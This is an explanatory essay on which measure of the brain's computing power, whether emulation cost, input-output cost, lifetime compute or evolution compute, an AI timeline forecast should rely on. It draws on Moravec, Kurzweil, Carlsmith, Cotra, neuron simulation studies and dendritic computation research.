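# Which brain compute quantity an AI timeline forecast needs

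## The four quantities and how they differ

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will be able to do what human minds can do. Many start from the human brain because it can already do all of this. If researchers knew how much computing a brain does, they could use the speed and price of computers to estimate when machines will do as much. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known forecasts of this kind between the 1980s and the 2000s. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reworked the estimates in far more detail.

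"The compute of the brain" has at least four meanings. It can mean the computing power needed to simulate the brain's cells, or the power needed to do what the brain does by some other method. It can also mean all the computation one person's brain performs while that person grows up, or all the computation in every nervous system since neurons first appeared. The first two are rates and the last two are totals, so they have different units, and the figures differ by tens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

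### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, as litres measure an amount of water. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure a rate, like litres per second from a tap. Researchers write these large numbers in shorthand, where 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

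For scale, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the V100, a graphics chip then selling for about $10,000, at roughly 1e14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached roughly 4e17 FLOP/s. A computer also has to store information and move it quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that it can, so a machine with enough FLOP/s on paper might still not match the brain.

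Older forecasts use other units. Moravec counted in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and Kurzweil in "calculations per second". Neither converts exactly into FLOP/s, but the estimates are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

The distinction between a rate and a total corresponds to the distinction between running an AI model and training it. Running a model means giving it an input and computing its output, and the compute needed per second depends on how fast the model has to answer. Before a model can do anything useful, a developer has to train it. A modern model contains a huge number of adjustable values. To set them, the developer runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the output was, adjusts the values slightly, and repeats the process, often many millions of times. The total compute this takes is called the training compute.

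### Neurons and synapses

Neurons are cells specialised for signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites carry signals from other neurons to the cell body. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, whose far end splits into branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, a narrow gap between one neuron's axon and, usually, another neuron's dendrite. There the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that push as a single number, the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, which is one way brains learn.

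A human brain has about 1e11 neurons. Carlsmith's shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), puts the synapse count at 1e14 to 1e15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

Many estimates of the brain's computing power multiply these counts by an amount of computation per neuron or per synapse. The counts are fairly well established, but the amount of computation per unit is uncertain. In the simplest model, each synapse multiplies an incoming spike by its weight and the cell body adds up the results. This takes little computation and is close to what the units in an artificial neural network do. But if dendrites also compute before signals reach the cell body, the simple model may leave out something important, and each neuron would take more computation to model. The neuron multiplier is the factor by which such a finding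 would raise the estimated computation per neuron.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and noticed that they start from different defaults. Some start with simple neuron models and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Both groups can maintain their positions for a long time because nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain.

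### Four definitions

| Quantity | Unit | Typical figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation cost | FLOP/s | 1e19 and up, depending on the detail | How fast must a computer be to simulate the brain's neurons in biophysical detail, in real time? |
| Input-output cost | FLOP/s | 1e15, within a range of 1e13 to 1e17 | How fast must a computer be to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, by whatever internal means? |
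| Lifetime compute | FLOP | 1e24 | How much computation does one human brain perform between birth and full competence? |
| Evolution compute | FLOP | 1e41 | How much computation did all nervous systems perform, from the first neurons to modern humans? |

The estimate of emulation compute is the least precise, because "biophysical detail" can refer to many levels of detail. The 1e19 figure comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and covers only the important nonlinearities in each neuron and connection. Simulating individual molecules would require far more compute.

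Carlsmith estimated input-output cost. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only bridge you have ever seen is made of steel. You could study the steel bridge and conclude that 100,000 bricks would do the same work, but 50,000 might also be enough, and no number of bricks "equals" the steel bridge. Similarly, a computer might match the brain's performance with much less compute than the brain's own workings suggest.

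Both totals are from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra calculated lifetime compute by multiplying 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, about 32 years.

Emulation cost and input-output cost are rates, while lifetime compute and evolution compute are totals. Comparing a rate with a total, like comparing a speed with a distance, requires a length of time. For example, a computer running at 1e19 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP in a little over a day.

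A computer that falls short of a required rate can still run the system slowly, but if it falls short of a required total, somebody has to wait or buy more computers before the system exists at all. If Fugaku could use all of its 4e17 FLOP/s, it could run 400 systems at once that each need 1e15 FLOP/s. It could also run a brain emulation that needs 1e19 FLOP/s, but would take 25 seconds to simulate one second. It would finish the lifetime total in about 29 days and the evolution total in about 8 quadrillion years.

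Cotra makes a similar distinction by comparing the brain's FLOP/s to the power an artifact draws while it operates, and the brain's lifetime FLOP to the energy used to manufacture the artifact.

### How the quantities got mixed up

Moravec based his forecasts on a rate, measured in operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recounts how his estimate changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 1e12, which colleagues thought horribly pessimistic. In the mid-1980s he started over from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and got 1e13 for the whole brain. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the mid-1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons and got 1e14.

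Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the final version of the calculation. The retina seems to make about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines with that much computing power in the 2020s.

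Moravec made clear that his figure is an estimate of input-output compute. Divided among the brain's neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second each, which he said was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2e16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. By 2005 he was separating two of the quantities in the table. In the appendix to his book, he allows 1e16 for a "functional simulation" of the brain and 1e19 for one that includes the nonlinearities in every neuron, then uses the lower number for his dates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes the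 book's prediction of a technological singularity around 2045 as largely an extrapolation from hardware in its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Moravec expected human-level programs to arrive once ordinary researchers could afford brain-level hardware, because programs that read print or followed roads had improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster machines. In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, progress would speed up if a few researchers were given supercomputers and the rest were fired.

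The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. Several supercomputers had passed 1e13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and by 2020 a well-funded hobbyist could reach 1e14 with a V100. Human-level AI did not appear at either point. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the current range of expert discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the predicted dates may still turn out to be reasonable, although the argument behind them had a gap.

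A fast computer is useless without software, as both Kurzweil and Moravec knew. Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come partly from scanning brains and copying their design. Moravec foresaw the split between training and running. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would process large training sets and then copy the results into thousands of robots. If the robot's computer does 1e14 operations per second, the factory's does 1e17, or about 3e24 in a year. His dates, however, depend on the price of the robot's computer. Copying makes training cheap per robot, but someone still has to pay for all of the training before there is a first robot to copy.

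Training a neural network can take far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. A forecast based only on when hardware will be fast enough to run such a system leaves out most of the compute needed to develop it.

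So forecasters went looking for the brain's own training bill. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly imagined dialogue, has a character make exactly this move around 2006. The character faults Moravec for counting what intelligence costs to run and not what it costs to create, and adds up the computation done by every brain before modern humans instead. (Yudkowsky thinks the new sum is no better than the old one, since brains and computers use computation so differently.)

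Even if one accepts this step, it is not obvious when the brain's training began. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, points out in its guide to Cotra's work that one could start counting at a person's birth or at the first neuron. The choice changes the compute estimate by 17 orders of magnitude. Google trained its language model PaLM, released in 2022, with about 2.5e24 FLOP, which is more than the lifetime total but far less than the evolution total.

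The rates still affect the totals. Training a model means running it many times, so a model that takes more compute to run generally takes more to train, and Cotra's lifetime figure is itself a rate multiplied by a length of time. An error in the rate can therefore carry over into the total. Carlsmith mentions one detailed model of a single neuron which, if every neuron needed the same treatment, could put the whole brain at about 1e21 FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate. Using that rate in Cotra's multiplication would raise lifetime compute from 1e24 FLOP, which is less than Google used to train PaLM, to 1e30 FLOP, which is several hundred thousand times more than PaLM used. It is much less clear that the rate belongs in that calculation, because a neuron that is hard to simulate does not necessarily do a million times more useful work. If neurons are more complex than the usual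 estimates assume, a forecaster needs to know which of the four quantities rises and whether an AI forecast depends on that one.

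## The cost of simulating neurons in biophysical detail

A discovery about single neurons affects the estimate of the compute needed for emulation more directly than it affects the other three quantities, because an emulation simulates the brain neuron by neuron. The estimate depends mostly on how much of a neuron's physics the modeller includes, and that choice can change it by more than 25 orders of magnitude.

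*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

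Brains are noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom only require an emulation to behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise. It does not have to match the original spike for spike.

### How to simulate a neuron

The voltage in a neuron varies along its branches and changes continuously over time. A computer works with a finite list of numbers at separate moments, so the modeller has to divide the cell into sections and time into steps.

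The modeller first divides the cell into compartments, pieces so short that the voltage inside each one is nearly uniform. A common guideline is that neighbouring compartments should differ in voltage by only about 5%. This allows compartments 100 to 200 micrometres long on a plain stretch of fibre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), but where a dendrite branches heavily, they must be 10 micrometres or shorter. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or roughly one per synapse.

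The modeller then treats each compartment as a small electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and each type of ion channel acts as a resistor whose resistance changes as the channels open and close. One equation gives the speed at which the voltage changes:

C × dV/dt = I − g₁(V − E₁) − g₂(V − E₂) − …

Here V is the voltage, C is the charge the membrane stores per volt, and I is the current coming in from synapses and neighbouring compartments. Each of the other terms is the current through one type of channel, where g measures how easily ions get through and E is the voltage at which that current would stop.

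The calculation is difficult because the g values keep changing. Channels open and close in response to the voltage, which in turn changes the voltage. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the sodium and potassium channels that produce a spike. They described each channel as having gates, with an equation for how fast each kind of gate opens or closes at a given voltage. Working out a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours.

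A computer solves the same equations in small time-steps. At each step, it uses the current voltages and gates to calculate how fast each is changing, assumes those rates hold for a fraction of a millisecond, and updates all the values. If a compartment is at −65 millivolts and its voltage is rising by 20 millivolts per millisecond, it will be at −63 millivolts after 0.1 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that includes them needs around 10,000 steps for each simulated second.

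### From one neuron to a whole brain

The FLOP per second needed to simulate the whole brain is the number of neurons times the compartments per neuron times the FLOP per compartment in each step times the steps per second.

The simplest biophysical model uses Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and treats the whole neuron as one compartment. Carlsmith takes his cost figures from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted about 120 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step. That is 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

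Izhikevich's spiking model takes about a hundredth of the compute that the Hodgkin-Huxley model does. It leaves out the ion channels and has just two equations, one for the voltage and one for a slower variable that pulls the voltage back down. At 13 FLOP per millisecond, simulating a neuron takes 13,000 FLOP/s and simulating the brain takes about 1e15 FLOP/s. Izhikevich derived the model from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and the simplification loses surprisingly little. In his comparison of neuron models, it reproduced 21 biological features, such as firing more slowly as a stimulus continues, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduced 19. The simplest model in the comparison, which takes 5 FLOP per millisecond, reproduced 3.

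But Izhikevich compared responses to a current that arrives at the cell body, so his comparison leaves out whatever the dendrites do. If each of 10,000 compartments takes as much compute as one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the brain takes about 1e21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom track ten changing quantities in every compartment and get 1e22. Carlsmith gives about 1e24 for the brain, with a question mark, based on a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex (the brain's outer layer). His figure is very rough because he scaled it up from the compute used by an artificial network that other researchers had fitted to the model. A forecaster who chooses to simulate dendrites in detail therefore still faces estimates that span three orders of magnitude.

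Synapses add to the bill, and how much they add depends on how the program handles them. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, a program that updates every one each millisecond makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. If neurons fire about once a second, a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives makes a thousand times fewer. This helps explain why Sandberg and Bostrom put a network of simple spiking neurons at 1e18 FLOP/s when the neurons themselves might need only 1e15. (Carlsmith points out that 1e18 does not fit their own method. They assume 1e15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 1e19.)

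### Why there is no natural upper limit

Sandberg and Bostrom list increasingly detailed ways to simulate a brain and estimate what each would cost in real time:

| Level | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Spiking neural network | Spikes of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 1e22 |
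| Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism | 1e25 |
| Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 1e26 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of proteins that have joined together | 1e27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell those proteins are | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | Position and movement of every molecule | 1e43 |

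They also list a quantum level, but do not attempt a figure for it.

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain Project to simulate mammalian brains, has given two very different figures. According to Carlsmith, a 2012 article reports Markram's estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed brain simulation, and in a 2018 video Markram estimates 4e29 FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation. The term "molecular" is also ambiguous. The table's figure of 1e43 comes from following 1e25 molecules individually, in steps of a quadrillionth of a second, and is more than 13 orders of magnitude above Markram's molecular figure.

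A modeller can always add detail to a simulated neuron by using smaller compartments or shorter time-steps, or by replacing a chemical's concentration with its individual molecules. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that more computing power has made more realistic neuron models available. The compute needed for what counts as a detailed simulation therefore tends to grow as computers improve.

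A modeller can justify leaving out the detail below some level only if that detail doesn't affect what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A computer chip has it, since you can work out what a program will do from its bits without tracking the currents in the circuits. A turbulent fluid does not, so predicting its large movements requires simulating the small ones too. If no level of the brain had scale separation, brain emulation would be infeasible.

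Nobody knows what level of detail a brain emulation needs. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation in Oxford, participants generally placed it somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two participants thought simpler models might be enough, and two thought an emulation might need to include protein complexes or their distribution, at least at first. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

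This affects how the neuron multiplier works, because compartment models already include dendrites. A discovery that dendrites do a lot of computing would not increase the compute these models need, but it would be a reason to reject the models without dendrites, which need 1e15 or 1e17 FLOP/s. A forecast that relied on one of those would have to move up to 1e21 or more, while one that already assumed 1e22 might not have to change.

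### What researchers have simulated so far

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 1e11 simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 1e15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them, a method that cannot reproduce the connections of any particular brain.

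Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a much faster run from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real-time speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The neurons were simple and had an average of only about 600 synapses each, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells.

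The most detailed large simulation of 2025 covered a much smaller brain area. Dueweke (2025) reports that the Allen Institute in Seattle and its partners simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a tree of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

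The mouse run also gives a rough check on the estimates for the human brain. If it had used all of Fugaku at 4e17 FLOP/s for those 32 seconds, it would have taken about 1e12 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating 1e11 neurons in real time would take about 1e23 FLOP/s, which is within the earlier estimates of 1e21 to 1e24 for compartment models. The actual figure for this program is probably lower, because programs rarely use a computer's full speed and the run may not have occupied the whole machine.

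GeekWire reports that the researchers built the mouse model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connectivity, so it is not a copy of any one mouse. They had no complete wiring diagram to copy, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone had fully mapped was a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons.

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the fruit fly's complete wiring diagram to model all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in its brain. According to Schons, each simulated neuron calculated its firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether those connections excited or inhibited it. When the researchers fed sugar signals into the taste neurons, the activity that spread through the model matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, but most of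 the simulated brain was silent, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate. More processing power would not have fixed these limits, because a fly-sized simulation with simple neurons can run on a home gaming computer.

### What limits emulation besides compute

The clearest evidence that compute is not enough comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of its connections in 1986. Simulating every neuron with a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model would take less than 1e9 FLOP/s, a few millionths of what a V100 can do. Even at 1e13 FLOP/s per neuron, as implied by Carlsmith's rough figure for a pyramidal cell, the simulation would need less than 1% of Fugaku's capacity.

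As of autumn 2025, though, no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, models the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can do basic crawling but cannot yet match the real worm's ability to follow chemicals, seek out comfortable temperatures or learn. Signals in OpenWorm travel from the neurons to the body, but not back. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, has reproduced basic responses to sensory input and a realistic zigzag crawl.

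The main thing missing is data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but reveals little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which ion channels a neuron has. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a small subset of the worm's channels, so OpenWorm fills the gaps with values from other species. The worm's neurons are also hard to record while it crawls, because it bends and swings its head. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons, for minutes at a time.

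The wiring diagram can also be misleading. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the diagram, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. A simulation that left out these chemicals could behave wrongly even if it solved every compartment's equations correctly.

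Another approach skips the biophysics and learns directly from recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is simulation rather than emulation, because the networks do not reproduce the processes inside the worm.

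Simulations of larger brains run short of memory before they run short of computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 graphics chip, is fast enough but holds only 0.288 terabytes, so the model has to be split across several chips that exchange signals quickly. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20,000 graphics chips, which would still spend most of their time moving data.

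An emulation would also need to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. Schons adds hormones and some non-neuronal cells to the requirements, and says that no existing model meets them all.

### Using emulation cost in a forecast

Forecasting when brain emulation will arrive requires choosing a level of detail and estimating the computing power it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level. If prices followed the trend in supercomputers, the dates were 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome. With the slower trend in ordinary computers, they were 2042, 2068 and 2087, so the choice of hardware trend matters as much as the choice of level.

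These dates are only for the hardware, and collecting the data may take longer. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing of neurons. Schons now thinks newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million, and expects a human emulation within decades but not within the next few years. The first emulation may need more compute to run than later ones, because its builders will not yet know which details they can leave out.

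An AI forecast needs the compute required to emulate the brain only if no simpler system could have the same abilities. Still, Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that nobody knows how much simplification is possible, so the sensible default is the most conservative (highest) estimate of compute. Larson also suspects that simple models have succeeded on certain circuits because those circuits are simple, in which case the rest of the brain could be harder to model. De Schutter argues that many common simplifications have little scientific basis and that researchers keep using them largely out of habit.

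These are good reasons to keep building detailed models, since comparing them with simpler ones helps show which details can be left out. They are weaker reasons to use a high compute estimate in an AI forecast. As Carlsmith points out, how neuroscientists should do their research is a separate question from what we should expect them to find. "The most conservative estimate" also isn't a definite number, because someone can always propose a more detailed simulation. Language models already write and converse much as people do, using artificial units without ion channels or dendrites, so biophysical detail is unnecessary for at least those abilities. Anyone who wants to base an AI forecast on the compute needed for emulation would have to name an ability that does depend on such detail.

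## What experiments on single neurons show about their complexity

Most arguments that neurons do more than simple models assume are about dendrites, which combine signals on the way to the cell body. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to reproduce this. Researchers have fitted artificial networks to one simulated neuron and got estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

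### How dendrites compute

Suppose two synapses each raise the voltage at the cell body by 1 millivolt when they act alone. If dendrites only passed signals along, the two together would raise it by 2 millivolts. In a real neuron, the total depends on where the synapses are. Their effects roughly add up if they are on separate branches, but if they share a branch, the first synapse changes the local voltage, which changes how much current the second lets in.

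A neuron's combined response to several inputs can be smaller than the sum of its responses to each input alone, because the current through an open channel shrinks as the voltage approaches the level at which the current would stop. The combined response can also be larger, because dendrites contain channels that open when the voltage rises. If enough of them open, the branch produces its own spike.

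NMDA receptors have a similar effect. Many excitatory synapses have both AMPA and NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors open whenever the neurotransmitter arrives, and their current fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors pass little current unless the voltage around them is already raised, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. A synapse with NMDA receptors therefore has a stronger effect if neighbouring synapses have been active recently. If enough of them are active together, the current raises the voltage, the higher voltage lets in more current, and the branch produces an NMDA spike.

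Dendritic spikes seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings from 2017 in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use energy, and the brain has little to spare, so they probably do something useful. But they may not make the neuron's overall behaviour more complicated. Signals weaken as they travel down a long dendrite, and some dendritic channels may just boost them so that distant synapses count as much as near ones. That would make a real neuron behave more like the simple model.

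### Neurons as small networks

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues compared a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron with two small artificial networks. The one-layer network weighted and added all the inputs, then passed the total through a single nonlinear function (one whose output is not proportional to its input). The two-layer network did this first for the synapses on each branch, then again at the cell body for the branches' outputs. According to Carlsmith, the one-layer network explained 82% of the variance in the neuron's response and the two-layer network explained 94%. The branches therefore matter, but a model without them explained most of the variance.

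*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the cell body and main upper dendrite of human neurons at the same time. They discovered a new kind of dendritic spike, carried by calcium. Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all-or-nothing, these were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when the input was stronger.

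In a computer model of the cell, this allowed the dendrite to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means responding to input X alone or input Y alone, but not to both. A unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute XOR, because if X and Y each reach the threshold alone, they also reach it together. In the same model, the cell body computed OR, and other dendrites used NMDA spikes to compute AND.

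A single human neuron can compute XOR, whereas an artificial network needs at least two layers to do so. But those layers need only three units in total and take about a dozen FLOP, so a neuron can have abilities that a single artificial unit lacks and still take little compute to imitate.

### A deep network fitted to one neuron

The case for a very large neuron multiplier rests mostly on one experiment. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a neuron and measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed.

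The neuron was itself simulated, using a compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The researchers sent random spikes into synapses all over its dendrites. The input ranged from nothing to about what 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory synapses would deliver, and the cell fired about once a second on average. The artificial network received the same spikes and had to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

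The first test of the method used an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up inputs whose effects fade over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) predicted its behavior almost perfectly.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to fit, and only a temporal convolutional network did it well. Each unit in such a network takes input from a stretch of recent time and applies the same weights at every moment. The network had seven layers of 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.9911, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without.

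That score is a little less impressive than it looks, because only about one millisecond in 1,000 contains a spike. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one. That is about two false alarms a second, or two for every real spike, although some may be real spikes that the network placed a millisecond or two early or late.

The researchers then removed the NMDA currents and increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well on this simplified cell, with an AUC of 0.9913. The single-unit network still failed, so other features of the cell also add complexity, but most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to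 eight layers to match the full cell.

Beniaguev and colleagues also modelled a single branch of a mouse neuron, with nine synapses that had NMDA receptors. A network with four hidden units was enough to imitate it. One of those units responded mainly when the synapses became active in order, from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A single branch therefore takes little compute to imitate, even with NMDA receptors, and the deep network was only necessary for a whole tree of branches.

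### What the network would cost for a whole brain

Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run this network in place of every neuron. Each of the 128 channels in the first layer takes in 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond

Each of the other six layers takes in 128 channels from the layer below:

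6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds per millisecond

The total is about 9 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. At two FLOP per multiply-add, each neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, so 1e11 neurons take 2e21 FLOP/s.

Even so, the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model it imitated. It reproduces only the cell's input-output behavior, so it would not count as an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. The result matters mainly for estimating the compute needed to reproduce that behavior.

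### Does a neuron compute as much as the network that predicts it?

A neuron doesn't necessarily do as much computing as the deep network needed to predict it. Carlsmith makes this point with the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer can. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* presents the seven-layer result as if the neuron must do as much computing as the network.

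Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. Researchers think the physics of its dendrites and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. Predicting the neuron's voltage from that physics would take a detailed model, but a program could do the same three operations directly, so simulating a neuron might take far more compute than reproducing its function.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a more direct test, teaching a layer 5 neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are powerful computers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model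 of a layer 5 cell on a simpler task, sorting up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. A perceptron, a single artificial unit, can learn this sort of task.

A neuron also can't learn everything the matching network could. The network has about 10 million adjustable weights, but Beniaguev and colleagues assume that learning in the real neuron corresponds to changing only the weights that represent its input synapses. They take the remaining weights to represent fixed properties of the cell.

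The estimate is also uncertain because the target was a simulation. Nobody has full recordings of a living neuron's inputs, so we don't know how closely such models match real neurons under natural conditions. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith it isn't obvious that these models capture what a neuron does. The estimate could be too low as well as too high, since a real neuron might be harder to predict than the simulated one.

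The random inputs could also bias the result in either direction. They forced the network to handle many patterns that a real neuron may never receive. But they may have included too few of the tightly clustered inputs that trigger dendritic effects most strongly.

The experiment also required predictions accurate to the millisecond, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain needs such precision. Some systems clearly do, such as the one barn owls use to locate sounds. In other cases, only the number of spikes over a longer period may matter. In one simulated network, a single extra spike completely reorganised the activity within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that constantly shifts their spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of each one.

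Real neurons don't respond to the same input in exactly the same way each time. In a 2014 study of layer 5 cells in a dish, a model with only two compartments scored 50% on a measure of how well its spikes coincided with the cells' spikes. This was 72% of the best score the cells' own reliability allowed, so the cells matched their own earlier responses only about 70% of the time. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all.

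Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound. They tried only two types of network, and training could have missed a smaller one that works. They published their data so others could look for a smaller network.

### Smaller models of the same neuron

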